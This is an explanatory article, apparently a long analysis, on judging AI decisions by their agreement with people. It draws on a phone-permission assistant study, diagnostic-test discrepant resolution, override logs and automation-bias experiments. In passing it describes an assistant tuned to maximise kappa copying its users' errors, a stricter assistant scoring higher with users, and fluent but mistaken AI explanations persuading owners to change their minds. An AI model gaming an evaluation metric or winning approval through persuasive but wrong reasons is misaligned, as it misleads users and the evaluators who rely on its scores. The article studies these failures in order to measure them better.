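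The models in this comparison are mostly old, though two newer ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus, did no better on the full set. Huotala and colleagues acknowledge that their result is ambiguous, since models that share much of their training data may agree because they are reliable or because they make the same mistakes. Correcting for chance cannot separate these explanations, because models that make the same mistakes are not agreeing by chance.

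The choice of coefficient can also change which task looks hardest. In *Navigating the Spectrum*, a 2024 comparison of an AI system with radiologists reading chest X-rays, agreement was lowest for fractures when measured by kappa, but lowest for pneumonia when measured by AC1 or PABAK. The researchers had reservations about PABAK because it describes a hypothetical patient population in which half of the patients have each condition.

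### Who was right

Kappa, AC1 and PABAK stay the same if you swap the AI's choices with the person's. A measure with this property can detect a connection between the two sets of choices, but it can't show which set is better.

This matters most where the AI is better than the person. The researchers' baseline counts all 72 refusals of essential requests as mistakes. The assistant repeated 2 of them. If it had repeated all 72 and changed nothing else, kappa would have risen from 0.03 to 0.94, while its agreement with the baseline would have fallen from 98.81% to 91.2%. A developer who tuned the assistant to maximise kappa would train it to copy its users' errors.

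The coefficients have one advantage over the adjusted agreement score. They need no verdicts, so an evaluator can calculate them from every first choice without assuming anything about unreviewed disagreements. But an evaluator can't use them to tell how those disagreements should have ended. Kappa would be 0.39 whether participants had sided with the assistant in all 611 of the allow-or-deny disagreements they reviewed or in none of them.

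An evaluator who calculates a coefficient from only the reviewed decisions loses even that advantage. In the permission study, where the researchers chose a mix of cases for review, the two sides had agreed in 53% of the reviewed cases (counting "allow once" as "allow"), compared with 70% of all cases. Erdmann and colleagues list such non-random sampling among the common errors in agreement studies, and subtracting chance agreement does not correct it.

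## Can agreement be counted as correctness?

The adjusted agreement score sets *c* to 1. The permission study can be used to check this value because 1,902 of its decisions were on requests with a baseline answer, which was "allow" for essential requests and "deny" for sensitive ones.

### Mistakes that the assistant and its users had in common

On sensitive requests, the baseline-based score is 93.48%. It uses the baseline only to settle disagreements between the assistant and the participant, so it counts every agreed decision as correct. Elsewhere in the paper, Groschupp and colleagues report that 86.51% of all the assistant's decisions on these requests match the baseline. They don't comment on the 7-point gap, but the way they built the score implies that it consists of requests that the assistant and the participant both allowed and should have denied. Agreed decisions made up 55.25%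 of the total, and 6.97 divided by 55.25 is 12.6%, so about one agreed decision in eight was wrong.

For essential requests, the same subtraction gives only 0.2 points, or 2 shared mistakes in 842 agreed decisions, so setting *c* to 1 does no harm there.

On sensitive requests, agreement was hardly a sign of correctness. The assistant was right in about 87% of decisions where the participant had made the same choice and 85% of those where the participant had chosen differently.

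The researchers also gave the privacy statements to a second model, Mistral Medium 3. Its results on sensitive requests, worked out here from the published percentages and so accurate only to within a few cases, look worse:

| Sensitive requests | GPT-4o | Mistral Medium 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both denied (both right) | 474 | 452 |
| Both allowed (both wrong) | 68 | 152 |
| Only the assistant denied | 375 | 291 |
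| Only the participant denied | 64 | 86 |
| Initial agreement | 55.3% | 61.6% |
| Score from baseline | 93.5% | 91.2% |
| Match with baseline, all decisions | 86.5% | 75.7% |

Mistral agreed with participants more often than GPT-4o did, but only because it allowed more of the requests that participants had wrongly allowed. A quarter of the decisions on which Mistral and participants agreed were mistakes. The two models are 2 points apart on the adjusted scores, but 11 points apart when every decision is checked.

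Participants' reviews did not reveal this. They approved 99.44% of the 539 agreed decisions they reviewed and rejected two. Judging by their reasons, both rejections concerned requests that they and GPT-4o had denied. Nobody objected to a shared "allow", although every shared mistake on sensitive requests is a shared "allow". The paper doesn't report how many of these reviews concerned sensitive requests, so the two figures can't be compared case by case. Still, someone who has let Instagram use the camera and then reads a reason for allowing it has little cause to reconsider. The 99.44% is decent evidence that *c* is close to 1 if "right" means what the owner wants on reflection, but very weak evidence that the decisions meet an outside standard.

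### The chlamydia dispute

Medical laboratories debated this question in the 1990s. The established test for chlamydia was cell culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium from a patient's sample. Culture misses many infections. Newer tests, which copy the bacterium's genetic material until there is enough to detect, found some of the infections that culture missed, but when they were scored by their agreement with culture, each of those correct results counted as a false positive.

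Laboratories responded by running a further test on the samples where the new test was positive and culture was negative. If the further test confirmed the infection, they reclassified the patient as infected and recalculated the new test's accuracy. This method is called discrepant resolution. The adjusted agreement score has the same structure, with the person's first choice in place of culture and the later review in place of the further test.

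Alula Hadgu, a statistician at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, criticized discrepant analysis in 1996. In this practice, the new test's result helps decide which samples are retested, so the check is not independent of the test. Lipman and Astles (1998) calculated the bias in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* and found that it usually makes the test look more accurate than it is.

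*Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (Green and colleagues, 1998) also partly defended discrepant resolution. It compared the method's bias with the bias from treating culture results as correct, under conditions typical of chlamydia testing. For specificity, the share of uninfected people whom a test clears, discrepant resolution had a small bias that was generally less than culture's. For sensitivity, the share of infected people whom a test detects, the comparison depended critically on whether culture ever gives a false positive.

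An example with invented numbers shows why that matters so much. Suppose 500 of 10,000 people are infected. Culture detects 400 of them. The new test detects 360 of those 400 and 90 of the 100 that culture missed, for a total of 450. The new test never gives a false positive, and the further test is always correct.

If culture gives no false positives either, the laboratory classes 490 people as infected. The new test's estimated sensitivity is then 450 in 490, or 91.8%, close to the true 90%. If culture instead gives a false positive for 1% of the uninfected, another 95 people count as infected. The new test correctly clears them, but the laboratory rechecks only the new test's positives, so it records these 95 as infections the new test missed. The estimated sensitivity drops to 450 in 585, or 76.9%. The 1% false-positive rate has lowered the estimate by about 15 points, which is the opposite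 direction from the bias that Hadgu was worried about.

### One table through every step

In February 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) brought together four of its advisory panels to discuss how companies should handle such discrepancies. The FDA's nonbinding *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) calls discrepant resolution "just a more complicated wrong solution".

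An appendix describes an invented study in which 220 people each take a new test and an older, imperfect one. The example also includes each person's true condition. A laboratory using discrepant resolution would learn this only for the nine people whose two results disagree.

| New test | Older test | People | Truly ill | Truly healthy | How discrepant resolution classes them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
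| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 | All 40 ill, without a check |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 ill, after a retest |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 ill and 3 healthy, after a retest |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 | All 171 healthy, without a check |

The two tests agree on 211 of 220 people, or 95.9%. The laboratory retests the other nine with a perfect method, which confirms the new test's result in eight cases. The laboratory adds those eight to the 211 and reports 219 out of 220, or 99.5%. The adjusted agreement score would be the same, since the approval rate for the disagreements is 8 out of 9.

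But the tests agreed on the wrong result for seven people, so the new test was right about 212 of the 220, or 96.4%. In the notation used for the score's error, *c* is 204 out of 211, or 96.7%. Because the retests were perfect, a(1 − c) accounts for the whole 3.2-point overstatement.

Three points may not sound like much. They are worse than they look, because six of the seven are ill people whom both tests cleared:

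| | Compared with the older test | After discrepant resolution | Compared with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All results right | 211/220 (95.9%) | 219/220 (99.5%) | 212/220 (96.4%) |
| Ill people detected | 40/44 (90.9%) | 45/46 (97.8%) | 44/51 (86.3%) |
| Healthy people cleared | 171/176 (97.2%) | 174/174 (100%) | 168/169 (99.4%) |

After resolution, the new test seems to miss one ill person, but it actually misses seven. The crude comparison with the older test also made the new test look too good on this measure, and the retests increased that error.

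The FDA objects less to the retesting than to the laboratory's assumption, made "without supporting evidence", that agreed results are right. The columns of a table revised this way show the older test's result for some people and the better method's result for others, so they have no single meaning. Under the guidance, sensitivity and specificity can be estimated without bias only if the retest is a reference standard and the laboratory also applies it to at least some of the people on whom the tests agreed.

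Disagreements can show which of two decision-makers is better without showing how good either one is. The nine retests show that the new test is right more often than the older one, and the guidance accepts this when the retest is a reference standard. It adds that the relative size of the difference can't be known without the true condition of the other people. But the difference in accuracy within the study can be calculated. Both tests get the same credit for the 211 agreed results, right or wrong, so the new test leads by eight minus one, or seven people in 220. By the same reasoning, GPT-4o beat the participants on sensitive requests by 375 to 64, a lead of about 32 percentage points, however many mistakes they shared.

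A value of *c* from one study doesn't carry over to another with a different mix of cases. The guidance shows this by quadrupling the number of healthy people in its example while both tests behave exactly as before. Agreement rises from 95.9% to 97.5%, and the share of agreed results that are right rises from 96.7% to 98.6%, because healthy people are easier for these two tests. In the permission study, *c* was nearly 100% on essential requests and 87% on sensitive ones, so an evaluator who checked only essential requests would have concluded that agreement was a good substitute for correctness.

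### When the adjusted score is still the better figure

Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, show that the FDA's example is not enough reason to stop at raw agreement. Two of the three worked for Becton Dickinson, a maker of diagnostic tests, but their argument is algebra that anyone can check. Errors in the older test usually make a new one look worse than it is. Discrepant resolution always raises the new test's figures, which may end up too high or may end up closer to the truth.

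They illustrate their own remedy with 3,000 invented samples. The two tests agree on 2,200, or 73.3%. A perfect method then checks 200 samples from each of the four combinations of results. It finds that both tests are wrong on 10 of the 200 shared positives and 30 of the 200 shared negatives, which scales up to an estimated 150 shared mistakes. The new test is right in an estimated 410 of the 800 disagreements. Counting those and all the agreements as correct would give an adjusted score of 87%, but subtracting the shared mistakes gives an estimated true accuracy of 82%. The adjusted score is therefore 5 points too high, while raw agreement is nearly 9 points too low.

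A simple rule follows from the formulas. If the reviews are accurate, the adjusted score is too high by a(1 − c), while raw agreement differs from true quality by (1 − a)d − a(1 − c). The adjusted score is therefore closer to the truth when

(1 − a)d > 2a(1 − c)

The adjustment helps only if the AI is right in more than two disagreements with the person for every mistake they share. The new test in the guidance was right in 8 disagreements and shared 7 mistakes, so the adjustment did harm. The adjustment helped in the example from Hawkins and colleagues, where the numbers are 410 and 150, and for GPT-4o on sensitive requests, where they are 375 and 68.

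Applying the rule requires an estimate of the shared mistakes, which reviews of disagreements don't provide. Hawkins and colleagues credit Meier with suggesting in 1998 that a random sample of the agreements be rechecked along with the disagreements. Hawkins and colleagues worked out the estimates and margins of error for this method. In their example, 800 checks give about the same precision on sensitivity as 1,450 checks on samples chosen without regard to the first two results.

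### What laboratories went on doing

The practice continued despite the criticism. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test*, an evaluation in Chinese hospitals, used DNA sequencing to settle disagreements between two tests for chlamydia and gonorrhea. On cervical swabs, sequencing supported the new chlamydia test in 19 of 32 disagreements. The paper reports the test's sensitivity as 99.4% after the disagreements were resolved, without correcting for infections that both tests missed.

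*Development and Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Test in a Low-Resource Setting* explicitly states how researchers in Fiji checked a new chlamydia test against an established one. They did no further testing when the two agreed, but when the two disagreed, they ran a third test and treated the majority result as true.

Under that rule, two matching results already form a majority, so the third test could not have overturned them even if the researchers had run it on every agreed sample. The rule therefore makes *c* equal to 1 by definition. It also counts the new test's own result when judging whether that test is right, which the FDA guidance specifically advises against. An AI evaluator uses the same rule when taking the majority of the model's decision, a human label and one further reviewer's label.

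*A retrospective evaluation of the Euroarray STI-11 multiplex system* appears to use the adjusted agreement formula. Of 44 samples on record as positive for chlamydia, the new test found 28. A retest of the other 16 agreed with the new test in 6 cases. The reported sensitivity is 34 out of 44, or 77%, and the 34 appears to be 28 plus 6. If so, the figure counts six samples as detected infections even though both the test and the retest found no infection in them. Moving those six out of the infected group would give 28 out of 38, or 74%. The difference is small here, but adding up all the cases where the test was right mixes correct negative results with detected infections.

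### When the AI makes the same mistakes as people

How often an AI and a person are both wrong depends on their error rates and on whether they tend to be wrong about the same cases. If their errors are unrelated, the expected share of decisions they both get wrong is one error rate multiplied by the other. If each is wrong 20% of the time, for example, that share is 4%. It could be as high as 20% if they are wrong about the same cases.

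The table shows how the score changes as the overlap grows. Each side stays at 80% accuracy, every decision is a yes or a no, and reviewers judge every disagreement correctly.

| Both wrong | Initial agreement | Adjusted score | True quality | Agreed decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (unrelated errors) | 68% | 84% | 80% | 6% |
| 10% | 80% | 90% | 80% | 13% |
| 16% | 92% | 96% | 80% | 17% |
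| 20% (identical errors) | 100% | 100% | 80% | 20% |

From one row to the next, the AI's score rises by one point for every extra point of mistakes it shares with the person, although its decisions get no better. Even perfect reviewers can't prevent this, because each extra shared mistake leaves them one fewer disagreement to review.

In the permission study, participants' mistakes overlapped weakly with GPT-4o's and strongly with Mistral's. Participants were wrong on 45% of sensitive requests, GPT-4o on 13% and Mistral on 24%. If their errors were unrelated, participants and GPT-4o would have shared about 60 mistakes. They shared 68, so most of the 7-point gap comes from how often participants were wrong, not from a tendency to make the same mistakes as GPT-4o. Participants and Mistral shared 152 mistakes, compared with about 107 if their errors were unrelated.

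Part of the overlap may come from the requests, since participants and models read the same descriptions. Groschupp and colleagues found that some models granted access when an app's reason merely sounded plausible. For instance, a booking app might seem to need the user's location because it deals with places. A reason like that can mislead a person just as easily.

Personalization can also lead to mistakes. Mistral did better on the six sensitive requests without the privacy statements, denying five of them, than it did with the statements. The researchers note that a personalized model will sometimes allow what both the baseline and the general model would deny, particularly for users who describe themselves as very permissive. The assistant then repeats those users' mistakes. But personalization doesn't always make the model more permissive. When the researchers also showed it eight of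 each participant's own decisions, agreement fell by about a point and the model became stricter.

A developer can make an ordinary improvement, such as giving an assistant more of its user's stated preferences, and see the assistant's ranking fall. Checking agreed decisions is therefore more important when a score is rising than when it is stable.

### Can statistics find the mistakes without a recheck?

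Statisticians have tried to estimate error rates when nobody knows any of the right answers. Their main tool is the latent class model, which treats the right answer to each case as hidden and estimates the error rates that best explain the pattern of answers from several raters.

Suppose a person, an AI and a second AI each allow or deny the same requests, and let π be the unknown share of requests that they ought to deny. For any pattern of answers, such as deny, deny, allow, the model sets

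P(pattern) = π × P(pattern, if "deny" is right) + (1 − π) × P(pattern, if "allow" is right)

In the simplest version, each of the two conditional probabilities is the product of three separate probabilities, one per rater. Three raters can produce eight patterns, whose shares must add up to 1, so the data provide seven independent figures. This matches the number of unknowns, which are π and two error rates for each rater. With two raters there would be five unknowns and only three figures, so an evaluator who has only the AI's choices and the person's can't use the method without further assumptions or a second group of cases.

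Multiplying the three probabilities is valid only if the raters err independently given the right answer. Keddie's (2024) thesis on tests for the causes of fever used simulations to study how this assumption affects estimates of a test's accuracy. Hawkins and colleagues call the assumption "highly questionable" in most cases. It also rules out any tendency for raters to err together, which an evaluator of agreed decisions needs to measure.

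Treating agreement as correctness can go badly wrong, as an example with 1,000 invented decisions shows. Three raters all say "allow" in 350 decisions and all say "deny" in another 350, and each of the six ways they can split occurs 50 times. A latent class model with independent errors fits these counts exactly. It estimates that each rater is 88.7% accurate, which implies that the raters are wrong on only one or two of the 700 decisions they agree on.

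A different account also fits the same eight counts exactly. In this account, half the requests should be allowed and half denied. All three raters are right in 600 cases, each is the only one wrong in 100, and all three are wrong in the remaining 100. Each rater's accuracy is then 80%, and one unanimous decision in seven is a mistake. Because the two accounts predict identical data, more decisions of the same kind wouldn't help to choose between them.

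Newer models allow for related errors, but they have to assume how the errors are related. The FDA guidance warns that different models can fit the data equally well and still give very different accuracy figures, and recommends reporting results from a range of models. For the 1,000 decisions, those results would include both 80% and 88.7%. A reference standard would distinguish between the two much faster. In 30 randomly chosen unanimous decisions, it should reveal about four mistakes if the second account is true and almost certainly none if the first is.

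## What does it mean when people let an AI's decision stand?

When a phone assistant decides first and its owner acts only to reverse it, the log records which decisions the owner overrode but no choices the owner made before the assistant decided. An evaluator can't calculate the initial agreement rate from such a log and may be tempted to use the share of decisions that stood instead.

Suppose owners override 5% of the assistant's decisions. If the other 95% count as agreement, the adjusted agreement score can't be lower than 95%. That score may be accurate, or the assistant may make many more mistakes that its owners never notice, or that they look at and accept because they trust the assistant more than themselves.

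Psychologists call this kind of deference automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. People may overlook signs of an error, or they may believe that the system's judgement is better than their own. How strong the bias is appears to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. The log is the same whether someone never looked at a decision or looked and deferred, even though the two problems need different remedies.

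### From overrides to errors

An evaluator can estimate the AI's error rate from the override rate, given two facts about the reviewers. Let *e* be the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong, *r* the share of those errors that reviewers reverse, and *w* the share of right decisions that they wrongly reverse. The override rate, *o*, is then the sum of the justified and the unjustified reversals:

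o = er + (1 − e)w

The right-hand side equals w + e(r − w). Subtracting *w* from both sides and dividing by (r − w) gives the error rate:

e = (o − w) / (r − w)

With 5% overrides, the formula gives these error rates:

| Errors that reviewers catch (*r*) | *w* = 0% | *w* = 1% | *w* = 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.6% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% | 8.2% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 25.0% | 21.1% | 6.3% |

The same log could come from an AI that is wrong about once in 80 decisions or from one that is wrong in a quarter of them. In the middle cell, the AI makes about 82 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. Reviewers catch 41 of them and wrongly reverse 9 correct decisions, for a total of 50 overrides. The other 41 mistakes are among the 950 decisions that stood. True quality is therefore 91.8%, below the 95% that the adjusted score would treat as the minimum.

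In *A Surprising Pitfall of Human Judgement and How to Correct It*, Goldberg derives an equivalent formula for human judges who check an algorithm's answers. In a simulation, the algorithm is right 70% of the time. The judges recognize 90% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones, but on average they estimate its accuracy at 64%. The usual margin of error, about 3 points either way, doesn't include the true figure because it accounts for random sampling error but not for the judges' mistakes.

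Goldberg also gives a formula for the uncertainty of the corrected estimate. In the letters used here, it simplifies to:

variance of e = [variance of o + (1 − e)² × variance of w + e² × variance of r] / (r − w)²

Suppose an evaluator has a log of 10,000 decisions, 5% of which reviewers overrode. In tests, reviewers overrode 50% of 200 known errors (*r*) and 1% of 200 decisions known to be right (*w*). The estimated error rate is then 8.2%, give or take about 3 points. Roughly three quarters of the variance comes from *w*, because that estimate rests on only two wrongful reversals. Testing reviewers on 2,000 right decisions would shrink the margin to about 1.7 points, while making the log ten times as long instead would leave it at about 3.

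Because the method divides by (r − w), the margin becomes very large when reviewers reverse right decisions nearly as often as wrong ones. Overrides then contain almost no information about errors. A negative error rate means that the override rate is lower than the assumed *w*, probably because the evaluator took *w* from reviewers who worked under other conditions.

### Planting errors to see who catches them

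A researcher can measure *r* by mixing decisions already known to be wrong into a reviewer's ordinary work and counting how many the reviewer reverses. Counting reversals of decisions known to be right in the same batch gives *w*.

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people recruited through Prolific to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and marked the figure above each table as correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and knew the right answers from earlier work by experts. They measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

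Participants caught 82% of mistyped or invented numbers, such as those with two digits swapped, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of figures that broke one of the definitions in the instructions, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. With 5% overrides and a *w* of 1%, a catch rate of 82% implies that 4.9% of decisions are wrong, and a catch rate of 31% implies 13.3%. An evaluator who plants only typing errors will therefore overestimate how many errors reviewers catch and underestimate the AI's error rate.

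Beck and colleagues also made corrections take more effort for half of the participants, who had to enter the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. This group made fewer corrections, missed more errors and rejected fewer right figures. Its overall accuracy was almost the same, at 68% compared with 66% for the others. A product team that adds a compulsory "tell us why" box to its override button could therefore see overrides fall even if the AI hasn't improved.

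A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, but people with a favorable view of AI missed more errors than skeptics did. Since *r* depends on who is reviewing, an evaluator can't safely measure it on volunteers who enjoy testing AI and apply the result to everyone else.

Duolingo, the language-learning company, tested the professional proctors of its English exam on their own job. People take the exam online at home, and universities use it for admissions. Software looks for signs of cheating, and the proctors review the recordings together with the software's alerts. AI Engineer's *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (2026) describes the experiment in a talk by Angel Ortmann Lee, a software engineer who works on the exam's security.

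The experiment was about copy-typing, in which a test taker types out a text they are reading instead of composing an answer. A detector checks the rhythm of the keystrokes for signs of this. The team took past sessions in which nobody had cheated and the detector had raised no alarm, and added fake alerts that pointed to particular moments. The proctors received these sessions as ordinary work, and their verdicts did not affect anyone's exam result.

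The proctors consistently scored above 90% on the company's accuracy calibration, yet they accepted half of the fabricated alerts. An evaluator who used the calibration score as *r* would have entered 90% into the formula instead of the 50% measured with the fabricated alerts. In the example with 5% overrides and a *w* of 1%, this would lower the estimated error rate from 8.2% to 4.5%.

Duolingo then changed the proctors' instructions but not the software. The new guidelines described alerts as preliminary and required proctors to find independent evidence in the video before upholding one. The estimated rejection rate for fabricated alerts rose from 50% to 71%, while the rate for genuine alerts rose from 9% to 13%.

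If every genuine alert in the study was justified, those last two figures are estimates of *w*. If proctors rejected 15% of all alerts under the old instructions, that would mean 14.6% of alerts were false. Under the new instructions, the same rejection rate would mean only 3.4% were false. The company ran the two studies one after the other and did not assign proctors to instructions at random, so something besides the wording may have changed. Even so, *r* and *w* need to be measured again whenever a product changes how it presents decisions for review.

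A planted error also has to resemble a natural one. Duolingo's detector had found nothing suspicious in the sessions that received fabricated alerts. When the detector raises a false alarm on its own, the typing probably does look odd, which could make the alarm harder to reject. In the emissions experiment, more than half of the scored figures were wrong, far more than would be acceptable in most products, and people may search less carefully when errors are rare. Beck and colleagues found that participants did about equally well whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. This is mildly reassuring, but three tables give people much less experience of a system than months of reliable service.

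### When the override is the mistake

An evaluator can easily forget *w*, because an override looks like a correction. One of the emissions figures was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants handled it correctly. An evaluator who counted the other 79%'s responses as corrections would have concluded that the AI had made an obvious error.

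Reviewers may also reverse a decision for a reason unrelated to the AI's accuracy. Lee describes software that detects headphones during an exam and prompts the proctor to decide whether to flag the session. When the object is a hearing aid, the proctor answers no, to avoid penalizing the test taker. If the company uses that answer as feedback on the detector, it records a detection error, even though the detector correctly found something that looks like headphones. Lee recommends asking separately whether the detection was right and whether it warrants recording a violation.

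The opposite error arises when a user accepts an AI's output and later rewrites or deletes it. A log that ends when the user clicks "accept" records this as approval. To detect the override, the developer has to compare what the AI proposed with what the user kept.

Reviewing only the decisions that people overrode isn't enough to measure an AI's error rate. For example, prescribing software may warn a doctor that two drugs interact, and the doctor can dismiss the warning. Suppose doctors at a hospital dismiss 60 of 100 warnings, and a pharmacist who later reads the patients' records judges 40 of the dismissals appropriate and 20 inappropriate. Two thirds of the dismissals were justified, but the software's error rate also depends on the 40 warnings that doctors followed. If all of those were sound, the error rate is 40%. If 10 were false alarms, it is 50%, and doctors caught 80% of the false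 alarms while wrongly dismissing 40% of the sound warnings. The pharmacist can distinguish these cases only by reading some of the records where the doctor followed the warning.

### Judging with and without the AI's answer

Researchers can plant errors only when they know the right answer. When they don't, they can still measure how much the AI's answer sways people by showing it to some people and hiding it from others.

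Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, used this method on a task that depends partly on interpretation. They asked crowdworkers to label excerpts from community conversations, for instance about why people in New York had or hadn't taken a COVID-19 vaccine. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts without help, and their majority view was the baseline. Other groups of five labelled the same excerpts after seeing labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, both old models now. A second collection of conversations, from Boston, served as a partial check. In all, 410 people produced more than 7,000 annotations.

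The people who saw suggestions strongly tended to adopt them, which significantly changed the mix of labels. When the researchers scored the models against these assisted labels, measured performance also rose significantly, even though the suggestions hadn't improved. It rose because the labels came from people who had already seen the suggestions.

Laziness doesn't seem to explain the result. In the New York task, people without suggestions spent an average of 54 seconds on an excerpt. People with suggestions spent 66 to 91 seconds, though they spent part of the extra time answering a question about whether the suggestions had helped. The two groups failed the built-in comprehension checks at similar rates, and the assisted group was more confident in its answers. An evaluator therefore can't rule out deference by showing that reviewers took their time.

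On a subjective task, some of the shift may be for the better, because a suggestion can draw attention to a theme the reader had missed. A court experiment comes closer to testing whether decisions improved. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. In each case a judge either required cash bail or released the person on a signature alone. A simple scoring formula based on age and criminal history recommended one or the other in every case, and the researchers randomized whether the judge saw the recommendation.

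| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge and formula agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Formula recommended cash bail, judge did not require it | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge required cash bail, formula did not recommend it | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Showing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true effect is probably between 2 and 10 points. The judge's decisions did not become significantly more accurate.

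The researchers can't measure how accurate the judge was in either group, because nobody can observe what a person held on bail would have done if released without it. They can still estimate the difference in accuracy between the groups, because chance decided which cases came with a recommendation. A judge errs by releasing someone who then misbehaves, which the researchers can count, or by requiring bail from someone who would have behaved well, which they can't. The uncounted errors equal the share of all arrestees who would behave well if released, minus the share who were released and did behave well. Only the first share is unknown. Random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from sampling error, so it cancels when the researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's.

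An evaluator with only the right-hand column would report 75.5% agreement and could not tell that the display had produced about 5.6 points of it. The extra agreement also did not show that the formula's recommendations were sound. The formula was harsher than the judge and would have led to more unnecessary bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no clear sign that the judge was more likely to override a recommendation when it was wrong.

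The table also allows a rough estimate of deference. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when its recommendation differs from their own judgement. Reliance can't be calculated from a log of AI-first decisions, because the log doesn't contain the person's own judgement. In the court experiment, disagreement fell from 30.1% to 24.5% of cases when the judge saw the recommendation. If seeing it never turned the judge against it, the judge deferred in just under a fifth of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. This is an average, and the experiment's design can't identify the individual cases.

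To find cases where people deferred to the AI, a researcher has to ask each person to decide twice, before and after seeing the AI's answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which concerns pathology, describes a strict measure of automation bias for this design. It counts only the cases where the person was right at first and then switched to the AI's wrong answer. This excludes mistakes the person would have made alone, which come from ignorance rather than deference. However, having already committed to an answer may make people more resistant to the AI than ordinary users who never formed one.

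### Where people do catch errors

Experts doing familiar work seem to resist wrong advice better than crowdworkers do. A *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. In all four studies without the bias, specialists did tasks that matched their real work. This was also true of a few of the nine, and their evidence of bias was much weaker.

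*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with the general public. Participants made an identification, received advice and could then change their answer. The study measured automation bias by counting switches to wrong AI advice, and found a rate of 9.0% among the public and 3.9% among the cadets. The experiment covered only errors from following bad advice, so it didn't test whether cadets also notice when an AI fails to raise an alarm.

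Duolingo's proctors were experienced and working on their usual task, but they still accepted half of the false alerts, so it is risky to rely on expertise alone. They did better once they had to find their own evidence. The emissions experiment is consistent with this, because participants were good at spotting a wrong figure when they could compare it directly with the table in front of them, but poor at it when they had to reason about the figure.

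However, reviewers who resist the AI do not always catch its errors. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of cases, but the AI's effect on the quality of decisions varied widely and was strongest for X-rays. On MRI scans, clinicians tended to keep their first judgement, which limited how much the AI could help. Such reviewers may have a high *r*, but they will also have a high *w*, and some of their overrides will replace a right answer with a wrong one.

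## Does a change of mind show that the AI was right?

Suppose a phone owner decides to let a hotel-booking app see their location, but the assistant denies the request and explains that the app can search by city name. The owner reads this and agrees, and the adjusted agreement score counts the change of mind as a success for the assistant. The owner's new verdict would be the same whether they had learned something they had missed or been won over by a fluent explanation.

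An owner's change of mind doesn't by itself show that the AI was right, even if "right" means what the owner wants on reflection. An explanation that misstates how an app works can persuade the owner to approve a decision they wouldn't want if they understood the app. Their approval also doesn't show that the decision meets an outside rule.

### Approval depends on who was stricter

Participants in the permission study saw the assistant's reasons along with its decisions. When it had contradicted them, their verdicts depended heavily on the direction of the disagreement:

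| Participant's first choice | Assistant's decision | Verdicts | Sided with the assistant | Rejected its decision | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Deny | 326 | 59.82% | 30.67% | 9.51% |
| Allow once | Deny | 65 | 64.62% | 24.62% | 10.77% |
| Deny | Allow or allow once | 220 | 27.27% | 64.09% | 8.64% |

Groschupp and colleagues take this as a sign that a cautious assistant can be both safe and acceptable to its users. On sensitive requests, where the baseline is always "deny", that is consistent with participants having learned something.

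The results for essential requests fit less well with the idea that a change of mind shows the AI was right. The assistant was right in a similar share of disagreements on essential and sensitive requests, but on essential ones it was right by allowing what participants had refused. Participants sided with it in only 36% of the essential disagreements they reviewed, compared with 52.74% of the sensitive ones. Their approval seems to have been linked more closely to whether the assistant was strict than to whether it was right. The 36% is based on few verdicts, though, because there were only 79 disagreements on essential requests in total. Participants may also have found a refusal easy to accept because the requests were hypothetical and no app stopped working.

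A stricter assistant can therefore earn a higher score. Mistral Medium 3, whose decisions nobody reviewed, agreed with participants slightly less often than GPT-4o (69.93% compared with 70.42%). But it was stricter than the participant in more of its decisions (23.65% compared with 19.15%). If participants had approved its refusals and permissions at the same rates as GPT-4o's, Mistral would have scored about 86% and GPT-4o about 85%.

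### What participants gave as their reasons

After each verdict, participants picked a reason for it. When they accepted a permission that they had first refused, 46% of the reasons concerned what the app does, 31% concerned technical details, and only 22% concerned their personal preferences. When they refused such a permission again, 54% of the reasons were that the assistant had misjudged those preferences. Participants mostly changed their minds because of facts, on which the assistant might well have better information, and mostly kept refusing because of their own preferences. This pattern is the best argument that they were learning from the assistant.

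Participants read only one side's argument, written by the system under test, and few of them could have verified a claim about an app's inner workings on the spot, so a change of mind may show only that the argument was persuasive. A participant who picks "technical details" as a reason found the details convincing, but those details may still be wrong.

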